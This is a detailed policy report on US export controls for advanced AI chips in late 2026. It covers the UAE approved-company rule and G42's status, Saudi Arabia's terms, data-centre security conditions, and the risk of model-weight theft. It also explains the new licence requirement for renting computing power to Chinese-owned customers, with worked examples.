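Oracle's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could order 10,000 B200s from a server maker in Taiwan without waiting for BIS to license the sale. The chips are subject to the EAR, and sending them to the UAE would normally require a licence, but Oracle is on the list of approved companies and its approval covers the subsidiary. The destination-based licence requirement does not apply if the subsidiary is both the ultimate consignee and the only end user.

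The exporter would still have to check how the chips would be used. If it knew that the subsidiary planned to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the November threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 333 B200s, it would need a licence despite Oracle's approval.

The approval does not cover state-owned companies unless BIS lists them separately, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, is a state-owned corporation rather than a government agency. If it wanted 2,000 processors to analyse seismic surveys, its supplier would need a licence, just as before July. ADNOC could apply to join the list, or rent the computing power from a listed cloud company.

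A UAE ministry could buy the same 2,000 processors without a licence. But if it hired a private contractor to receive and run them, the exclusion for contractors would apply. A ministry without the staff to operate its own data centre may therefore benefit little from its approval, unless its contractor is also on the list.

The fourth buyer is G42 itself, in the week after 6 April 2027. If BIS has given no notice and G42 has not secured a new approval, each new shipment to G42 will need a licence, including replacements for failed processors. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received, but moving them to an unlisted company inside the UAE would also need permission. The published text gives the date as 6 April, 270 days after the rule took effect. The law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives it as 10 April,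 270 days after the rule's publication.

BIS says in the preamble that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of its shares. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an Emirati newspaper article, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. A minority sale would not make G42 American under the test that BIS uses elsewhere for chips, which depends on a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent. It is unclear whether BIS would apply that test here.

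Even a successful conversion may not be enough, because the condition about becoming American appears in the preamble, while the note in the regulation ends both approvals on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. A cautious exporter would want to see that notice before shipping. If G42 applied again, it would have to do so by 2 March to leave time for the 30-day decision and the five-day notification, and BIS would still have to complete the listing after that.

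If G42 and its ultimate parent moved their headquarters to the United States, G42 could also use the November exemption for American companies, which would give it easier access to chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. But the move would make G42, which began as the UAE's national AI champion, less of an Emirati company.

### What the UAE offered

The rule carries out the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, an agreement that President Trump and the UAE's leaders announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its centrepiece was a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), starting with a 1 GW facility. If each Blackwell processor needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 1 GW would run about 500,000 of them and the full campus about 2.5 million.

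Those numbers far exceed what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single Emirati company. Half a million B200s amount to 18,000 million TPP, about three and a half times the rule's 2027 ceiling for one validated company in one country. But American cloud companies were to operate much of the campus, and the rule would have given them their own, larger allowances.

In return, according to the White House, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. The matching condition addressed an objection raised within the United States, that every processor sent to the Gulf is one fewer for American data centres. BIS made the same point in July 2026, describing the new access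 as consistent with the 2025 agreement and as coming "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

After the leaders' agreement, G42 waited until November 2025 for a large approval of its own, when the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for the company. G42 had agreed to run the chips under a special compliance framework. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called the approval "a defining moment" in a company statement carried in AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the campus's first gigawatt. At that pace, filling the campus would have taken a long series of separate licences, and the July rule removed the need for them.

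BIS put defence ties first among its reasons. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India held at the time. The designation does not itself authorise any export. BIS also credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. In regional news coverage, The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented chip access as a reward for wartime help, and *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) tied it to both security and investment.

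BIS put Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The UAE had pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, so the BIS figure probably includes money not yet spent.

The rule may also make some of that investment easier. Foreign investors in American companies with sensitive technology must sometimes notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that screens such deals. They can be required to file when exporting the company's technology to them would need US authorisation, but there is an exception for investors eligible for STA. Morgan Lewis conclude that the UAE government may now avoid some of these filings. G42 and Core42 probably cannot, because BIS did not approve them for STA.

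BIS justified the rule partly by the security of the goods, citing the UAE's own system for controlling strategic trade. It also keeps an export control officer in the country to work with local authorities. But the published rule does not assess how well the UAE's system has prevented diversion, and it devotes more space to the alliance with the UAE than to protecting the chips.

### Saudi Arabia's narrower terms

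Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain at about the same time but has gained much less under US law. During Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. The kingdom pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion in November. That month the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, and Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally.

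The Commerce Department approved Humain for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips on the same day as G42, with security and reporting requirements. The leading Emirati and Saudi companies had equal treatment until the July rule. Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, where advanced AI chips need a licence, and has no list of approved recipients, so a Saudi ministry needs a licence for chips that an Emirati ministry can receive without one.

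The difference also affects American companies. Amazon is on the UAE list, so it can supply a data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence. It can do the same in Malaysia under the November exemption. Neither provision covers a data centre in Riyadh. This gives a cloud company a reason to prefer Abu Dhabi for a project serving the whole Gulf, even if Saudi electricity or land is cheaper.

Humain has one advantage over G42: BIS has not asked it to become an American company. But licences can carry other conditions, and Humain needs further approvals for future purchases. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington gives other Gulf states comparable treatment. Saudi Arabia could then gain better status under US export rules, with only a few named companies able to buy chips freely.

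### The arguments over bilateral deals

Naming recipients suits a country like the UAE, which is one of the world's main hubs for re-exporting goods. One willing trading company is enough to divert chips. If BIS had given the whole country licence-free access, it would have had to trust every importer in Dubai to supply a data centre in Abu Dhabi. With a list, it can examine a few large organisations whose owners, sites and customers it can identify. A company with billions of dollars invested in one campus also has more to lose from breaking the rules than a trader who can close one firm and open another.

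Companies on the list no longer wait for approval of each order. BIS can also revise the list easily, since it can remove one company without downgrading the country. G42's approval will lapse without any action by officials, so the company has to show that it should continue. This also makes the approval a source of dependence for the UAE. The eight American companies' approvals have no end date, so BIS would have to act to withdraw them.

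Critics of the rule doubt that vetting the owner of a data centre is enough. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported their fear that G42 could rent its computing power to China. The chips would never leave Abu Dhabi, so inspectors counting servers would find nothing wrong. G42's history adds to the concern, because it had business ties with Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, before announcing that it was cutting them under American pressure.

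Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary as "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious commercial interest in that view, but a later change in the law supports it. When the July rule appeared, BIS had no general control on renting chips to Chinese companies. The November rule requires a licence for rentals above 12 million TPP, a limit that a campus with half a million B200s would reach by renting out less than 0.1% of them. The fear that G42 could legally rent large clusters to China without a US licence is therefore out of date. However, a customer could still hide its ownership, and the rule holds exporters responsible only for what they know or should have known.

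The objection to deal-making has become stronger. According to Morgan Lewis, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026, the day BIS published the UAE rule, that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. A government that wants the UAE's terms therefore has no general standard to work towards. It can improve its export controls, but it cannot easily offer help in a war against Iran or an investment pledge of $1.4 trillion. Outsiders also had no formal chance to comment before the UAE rule took effect, because US law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment period. BIS classed the rule as "not significant" for White House regulatory review.

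Defenders of the July rule can fairly reply that the earlier system was political too, since Poland received no explanation for its exclusion from the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. The July rule at least specifies who received access and which rights each recipient has. But BIS gave no reason for choosing these eight American companies over their competitors, who must now apply for what the eight received automatically.

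The most serious allegations concern a sentence in the rule's preamble about MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company. BIS stated that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid in USD1, a token tied to the dollar and issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. The issuer of such a token holds the buyer's dollars in reserve and can keep the interest, which on $2 billion at 4% would be $80 million a year.

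Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. The White House has generally answered questions about the family's businesses by denying any conflict of interest and pointing out that the president's children manage his assets. MGX benefits less than some of the criticism suggests. It is not an approved entity, and the regulation itself contains no equivalent of the sentence, so exporters still need a licence for each transaction unless another authorisation applies.

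The payment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, and Washington had strategic and commercial reasons to favour the UAE that were unrelated to cryptocurrency. But BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX. If it had published criteria for favourable review, outsiders could check whether MGX met them and whether other applicants received the same treatment.

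## Security conditions inside a trusted data centre

The UAE rule names the companies that may receive chips but contains little about how those companies must guard the chips. BIS gave much more detail in October 2024, when it opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. An operator that passed the vetting could receive chips, and nearly everything else a data centre needs, without a separate licence for each order.

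### How BIS planned to vet an operator

The programme's founding rule, in the Federal Register (2024), applied to data centres in countries where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed states in Country Group D:5. It covered any item on the US control list that the data centre needed and that required a licence for export there, except military goods in the "600 series" and items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

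The operator applied by requesting an advisory opinion, as companies in the UAE do today. It had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented this, and describe its dealings with any organisation on the main US lists of restricted or sanctioned parties. It also had to describe its network architecture and explain how it secured each site, who could enter or log in, how it checked suppliers and how it would respond to an incident.

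A "technology control plan" had to state how much computing power each end use required, so officials could compare the total with the operator's request. If an operator asked for 10,000 processors and its plan assigned 6,000 to cloud customers and 2,000 to a ministry, officials could ask what the other 2,000 were for.

The End-User Review Committee decided on applications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Its procedures require a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one. The Defense and Energy departments could therefore veto admission, which they cannot do under the UAE procedure.

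The committee also considered whether the host state had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. An interested company's government had to approach the Commerce and State departments to provide them. A well-run data centre's application could therefore fail if its government did not make this a priority.

BIS would send each successful applicant a letter listing the items it could import and the conditions attached, which would be adapted to the risks of the site. The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who could look for misuse of computing power as well as missing chips. Both the operator and any company re-exporting goods to it had to report to BIS every six months. The operator could move chips between its own approved sites but not pass them to another company in the same country.

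An operator could lose this status without breaking a rule. There is a precedent in the older version of the programme, for factories in China and India. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, that withdrew the status of Samsung and SK Hynix plants with about 120 days' notice. BIS presented this as a change of policy, and said it would license supplies to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. A data centre in the same position could keep its existing chips but would need a licence for its next order.

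### No known approvals and an uncertain legal status

No data-centre operator appears to have obtained validated end-user status. BIS publishes its list of validated end users in the regulations, so an approval would normally be visible. The large projects in the Gulf used individual licences instead. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that its licences for the UAE covered the equivalent of about 82,000 Nvidia A100s, an older processor. G42 and Humain also obtained approvals that month.

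The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an annex of minimum security standards to the programme. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), these standards were to take effect on 15 January 2026. By then BIS was no longer enforcing the rule, so no operator had to comply.

The programme's status since November 2026 is less clear. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, states that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the data-centre framework from the section of the regulations that contained it. If so, BIS removed the original October 2024 programme as well as the later additions. But BIS announced only that it was rescinding the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, so the original programme, which was three months older, may still be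 in force. An operator should confirm with BIS that the programme still exists before planning a data centre around it.

The conditions matter even if the programme has ended, because BIS can write any of them into an individual licence. Exporters still need an individual licence to ship to Saudi Arabia or to Malaysian companies without a US parent.

### What each condition protects against

The 2024 rule listed plans and example conditions, but not how officials would verify each one. Most of the checks in this table follow from the documents applicants had to supply.

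| Condition | Main threat | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Someone removes chips or attaches a device to a server | Site visits, door logs, camera records |
| Cybersecurity | Hackers steal data or models, or take control of servers | Outside assessments, system logs, incident reports |
| Staff vetting | An employee secretly works for a hostile state or restricted company | Screening records, lists of people with access |
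| Ownership and supplier limits | An owner applies pressure, or a vendor's equipment gives outsiders a way in | Ownership records, contracts, equipment lists |
| Customer screening | A restricted company rents the chips | Customer files and usage records |
| Chip inventory | Chips leave the site unnoticed | Serial numbers compared with export records |
| Regular reporting | The business changes after approval | Successive reports compared with inspections |

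The January 2025 annex went furthest beyond the original programme on cybersecurity. In 2024 an applicant needed a plan that complied with "relevant" standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The annex replaced this with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP High has about 410 controls, covering matters such as encryption, user accounts and backup power. An accredited assessor normally tests a provider every year, and the provider reports its known vulnerabilities monthly. An outside assessment is much stronger evidence of security than an operator's own plan. However, FedRAMP High is no longer a general requirement for validated data centres.

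The annex's test for dependence on Chinese chips and networking equipment was stricter than the 2024 version, under which the applicant had to show how it would keep prohibited vendors and technology out. The 2024 version would not necessarily have excluded a Chinese supplier that was on no US list. The stricter test gave more protection against a hidden weakness in a network switch, but an operator in a country with a lot of Huawei equipment might have had to rebuild its network before applying.

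Staff vetting is harder to verify than equipment. One example condition in the 2024 rule barred access by people working for organisations or countries of concern. Background checks can find an undisclosed job at a listed company, but an intelligence service can recruit an employee years after the check. Operators therefore also try to limit what one person can do. A technician who replaces failed processors needs to enter the server hall but does not need an administrator's password, and an administrator can work from another building. If the operator keeps these roles separate, a spy has to recruit two people to get both kinds of access.

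Inventories are the easiest condition to test. If a site should hold 10,000 processors and 1% are missing, an inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing processor, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The check works only if the inspector chooses the sample and sees the actual processors, because an operator's spreadsheet could list processors that are missing. Chips that transmit their location could reduce the need for visits.

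Customer screening has the firmest basis in current law of all the security conditions, because the November 2026 rule requires customers' ownership to be investigated whatever the status of the validated end-user programme.

### What security costs a small operator

Large cloud companies already meet most of these security conditions for their banking and government customers. For a small operator, much of the cost is new and does not shrink with the size of the site. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays and illness are included. Three posts need about 15 employees, who would cost about $750,000 a year at $50,000 each.

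For a data centre with 1,000 processors, that comes to $750 per processor per year, or 2.5% of the purchase price of a $30,000 processor. For one with 100,000 processors, it is $7.50, although a site of that size would probably need more guards. Outside assessments, secure software and compliance staff also cost less per processor at larger sites.

A small company can rent space inside a larger operator's secure building, which spreads the cost of guards and gates. The small company still has to manage its own servers, staff and customers, and it becomes dependent on a bigger competitor. It is also at a political disadvantage, because a government may readily give Washington assurances for a national AI champion worth billions of dollars but is less likely to do so for a university spin-off that wants 2,000 chips.

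Lighter rules for small sites would be reasonable if the main concern were training frontier models, which takes more than 2,000 chips. They would make less sense if the main concern were smuggling, because 2,000 chips at $30,000 each are worth $60 million, whatever the size of the data centre they came from.

### G42's agreements with Microsoft and Washington

The best-known private arrangement of this kind began in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. According to Microsoft (2024), the two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies. It covers compliance with rules on trade,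 security, responsible AI and business integrity.

Microsoft and G42 have not published the full text of their agreement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on UAE courts. Reuters reported that the agreement included customer checks and that Smith had discussed a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter physical access for chips and models. These terms give Microsoft a commercial means of enforcement that BIS lacks. But Microsoft is an investor in G42 and wants to sell cloud services in the UAE, so it would lose money if it found a serious breach and ended the partnership.

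Administrative control depends on which service a customer uses. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A cloud provider ordinarily controls the underlying machines and software, while the customer controls its own accounts and data. Microsoft could therefore cut off a service or apply a security update without G42's help. The two companies' public statements do not establish who has the final say over administrator accounts on G42's own clusters, and the companies have not named an independent auditor who reports to the public.

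For chips under its own control, G42 has built what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 describes this as a secure computing framework, developed under the guidance of both governments, that is meant to verify where the hardware is and who physically controls it, and to report continuously on its use. It also includes channels for dealing with regulators. When it announced the November 2025 chip approval, G42 said this framework would govern the chips' deployment.

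The list is promising, but it describes aims rather than test results. "Verify geolocation" could mean using software that measures network delays or having an employee scan barcodes. It would also matter a lot whether US officials receive the data directly from the machines or in a report from G42.

Fortune's report described G42 as overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, who is one of the most powerful people in the country's government. A host government's assurance normally adds a second check on the company, but here it is not fully independent of the company's own assurance. This strengthens the case for outside inspection, even if both assurances are true.

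The July 2026 rule may have weakened Washington's control over the arrangement. BIS can attach conditions to an individual licence and penalise a company that ignores them, but it cannot do this for chips that now reach G42 without a licence. Unless BIS put equivalent terms into G42's approval or a separate agreement, its main sanction for poor security is to let the approval lapse in April 2027 or remove G42 from the list. US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell which obligations still apply.

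### Data embassies

A "data embassy" is meant to prevent the host state from searching a data centre or seizing what is in it. The host agrees that another state's law will govern the data inside, or that its own officials will stay out. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian part without permission. If an invasion or cyberattack disabled the systems in Estonia, the government could use the copies.

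Under Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, data that foreign customers store with cloud providers in Bahrain can remain subject to the law of the customer's own country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three arrangements. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, an operator could run one under a foreign state's law, or a Saudi provider could apply foreign law to particular customers' data.

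These arrangements may reassure a European ministry or a bank that wants to use computing power in the Gulf, but they do not change US export law. A processor in a French data embassy in Riyadh is still in Saudi Arabia, so its exporter needs a licence. Immunity could complicate the security conditions, since American inspectors might need the consent of both France and Saudi Arabia to enter. A government negotiating a data embassy for controlled chips would have to include a right of inspection in the agreement.

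Foreign law also gives no protection against a hacker or a bribed engineer.

### Could a capable state still steal a model?

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying for its training. To serve customers from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a developer ordinarily has to store the weights there. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to 1 megabit per second, sending them takes 93 days. This gives security staff time to notice the copying, but the limit would also restrict how many customers the machines could serve.

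*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used scale for judging such defences. Its five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional but opportunistic attacks, such as those of a single skilled hacker.
- SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, with roughly ten experts and up to $1 million.
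- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people and $10 million.
- SL5 should stop most of those agencies' highest-priority operations, with about 1,000 people, years of preparation and up to $1 billion.

The conditions BIS described in 2024 would help most with RAND's first three security levels. Logging, staff checks and restricted access make theft harder for criminals and ordinary insiders. FedRAMP High adds further controls and regular testing, but it is meant to protect sensitive unclassified government data and does not correspond to any one RAND level. For SL4 and above, RAND recommended measures to protect the weights directly, including keeping very few copies, tightly restricting connections and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted during use. It judged SL5 to be out of reach at the time and thought developers would need help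 from national security agencies to achieve it.

US government approval has not always kept state hackers out of a provider's systems. In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including Gina Raimondo, who as Commerce Secretary was responsible for the chip controls. Microsoft already supplied cloud services under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval programme for cloud services. In 2024 a US government review board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. A small operator with the same certifications is unlikely to do better against the same attackers.

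Encrypted hardware, often called confidential computing, is meant to protect model weights even from the data centre's owner. The processor decrypts them only inside a protected area and proves to the developer that it is running approved software. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors, and used them to undermine the proof that Nvidia's protected mode relies on. Guards and cameras are therefore still necessary, but in a foreign data centre the guards work for the operator and are subject to the host state's law.

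Developers have acknowledged similar limits. When Anthropic, an American AI company, adopted stronger safeguards in May 2025, it restricted outgoing traffic from systems holding model weights and required two people to authorise some kinds of access. It still did not intend these safeguards to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

A host state with a strong intelligence service could probably defeat the published conditions if it made theft a priority and accepted the risk of losing future chips. That risk is a real deterrent for the UAE, which has planned a campus for millions of processors, but not for a third country that has no chip supply to lose.

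A developer can reduce its exposure by serving older or smaller models abroad and keeping its best weights in fewer, better-defended data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would have given the government part of this decision. BIS deleted that control in November 2026, so developers now mostly decide for themselves whether a foreign data centre is secure enough for a particular model.

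## Controlling who uses the chips remotely

Guards, inventories and staff checks keep chips inside a data centre, but they do not stop the operator from renting those chips to a company that could not legally buy them. Until November 2026, US export law mostly allowed such rentals, because BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 placed cloud computing outside the EAR. Exporting meant sending goods, software or technology abroad, and a customer who sent work to a remote machine and got the results back received none of these. According to Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also did not count it as an export when a foreign user ran a program on an American server, provided the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

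The chip controls of 2022 made this interpretation much more important. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report on iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. The controls barred iFlytek from buying Nvidia's A100 processors, but it could still rent them through third parties. A processor rented on a long contract is almost as useful for training a model as one the company owns.

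BIS discouraged some rentals before 2026. In May 2025 it warned that exporters could need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese party and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

Congress has tried to close the gap with legislation. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 12 January 2026, the House passed a revised version that would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving the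 US government such broad power over an international service. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Meanwhile, BIS has acted under its existing powers.

### What triggers a licence

In its rule of 19 November 2026, BIS kept the licence requirement on the chips and made it depend on who will use them. The rule does not require a licence for renting out a processor as such, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes it as treating remote access as an export.

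According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that they will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The requirement applies worldwide, so it covers data centres in Norway as well as Malaysia.

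In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. A start-up in Dublin counts as a Chinese customer if it belongs to a holding company in Cyprus that is owned by a group in Shenzhen.

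The threshold equals about 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 86 of Nvidia's newer Rubin processors. The Rubin count is based on Nvidia's advertised training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each processor, which gives 140,000 TPP. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so the threshold is only a little more than one rack.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between connected buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The connection can be purely digital, so the sites may be hundreds of kilometres apart.

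The rule also covers chips that an operator already has. Under the EAR, a new use or user within the same foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the chips never move. Suppose an operator in Spain buys chips for a local university and later gives a Chinese company access to them. If that takes the total for such customers above 12 million TPP, the operator needs a licence for the change. The server maker is not at fault if it had no knowledge of the plan when it shipped the machines, but the operator is responsible even if it bought them second-hand.

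Foreign-made goods can ordinarily fall outside the EAR if their American content is below a set share of their value, known as the *de minimis* level. BIS allows no *de minimis* level for this control, so a covered chip remains subject to the rule even when it is built into a foreign server.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the control exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This should help companies such as ByteDance, whose apps use recommendation models to choose which videos people see. The exemption could be hard to police, because a processor that ranks videos can also train a language model. An operator that relies on it would need usage records or contract terms that show what the customer is running.

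### A cloud operator with two sites

Suppose a Japanese cloud company runs linked data centres in Tokyo and Osaka, both with H100s. Japan is not subject to a destination-based licence requirement, so only the customers' identities matter.

| Customer | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Site | H100s rented | TPP counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Hangzhou | Tokyo | 400 | 6.33 million |
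| Singapore games studio | Shenzhen | Osaka | 300 | 4.75 million |
| Online shop, for recommendations only | Shanghai | Osaka | 500 | None, if the exemption applies |
| Carmaker | Stuttgart | Both | 5,000 | None |

The total is 11.08 million TPP, just below the threshold. A hotel group with a parent in Macau then asks for 100 H100s in Osaka. These chips would add 1.58 million TPP and bring the total to 12.66 million, so the operator needs a licence before it accepts the order. The operator may also need a licence to bring in more processors for the German carmaker, because the control covers chips for use in a data centre that exceeds the threshold.

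The operator could turn the hotel group away, apply for a licence, or disconnect the sites. If it disconnected them, Tokyo and Osaka would each provide 6.33 million TPP to customers covered by the rule, and neither would be near the threshold. But the operator could no longer move work between them when one is busy or out of service. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to these customers from the rest.

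The online shop is a larger risk than the hotel group. If it used its 500 processors for anything outside the exemption, they would add 7.91 million TPP, bringing the total to almost 19 million even without the hotel group.

The example assumes that BIS adds customers together, which is uncertain. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on computing power for "companies" with headquarters in the restricted places, which suggests a combined total. Wiley's alert describes a limit for "an entity". If BIS counts each customer separately, none of the Japanese operator's customers comes close to the threshold, and the operator can accept the hotel group without a licence. Until BIS settles this, it is safer to use the combined total.

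### Time limits for services already running

Data centres that exceeded the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. Without a licence, they must end the excess service or "face future export restrictions". US agencies may take up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary licence application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have a decision before the deadline.

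Chips already in transit on 19 November have a shorter grace period of 30 days, subject to conditions. The thirtieth day is a Saturday, and AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as Monday 21 December.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The rule on renting sits beside the older ownership test for buying, which has no minimum quantity.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence to buy a single H100, but it can rent 700 from a German cloud company without a licence, as long as that company's total for such customers stays below the threshold. Before November 2026, the subsidiary could have rented any number for ordinary commercial work.

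When BIS confirmed the ownership test in May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) let "bona fide" operators of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", provided they acted consistently with the EAR. The November rule sets an end date for some of that tolerance, though only for centres above the threshold.

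### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever rents them. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Megaspeed, for example, is based in Singapore, and US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. The requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries, so a data centre operator in Johor needs a licence to sell used servers to a Malaysian competitor.

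Exporters must file monthly reports to use the exemption for American companies, according to Stan. The exemption does not affect the limit on Chinese customers, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence for chips if it provides those customers with more than 12 million TPP.

The list of five could grow. Commerce plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

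The rule has already disrupted business beyond the added paperwork. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly unable to fill existing orders from the region, and banks have put some data-centre loans on hold. If Nvidia's halt covers every buyer, it is stricter than the rule, which still lets American companies receive chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, but that total includes contracts that may only be late.

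BIS also made it harder for restricted companies to have their own processors made. It already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre processors unless the factory or packaging company could show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to do so, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

### Where chips need a licence in December 2026

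With the AI Diffusion Rule gone, the law again starts from particular destinations.

| Destination | Does an advanced AI chip need a licence because of where it is going? |
|---|---|
| Macau and D:5 countries, including China and Russia | Yes |
| D:1 and D:4 countries, including Saudi Arabia | Generally yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, if the exporter reports the shipment |
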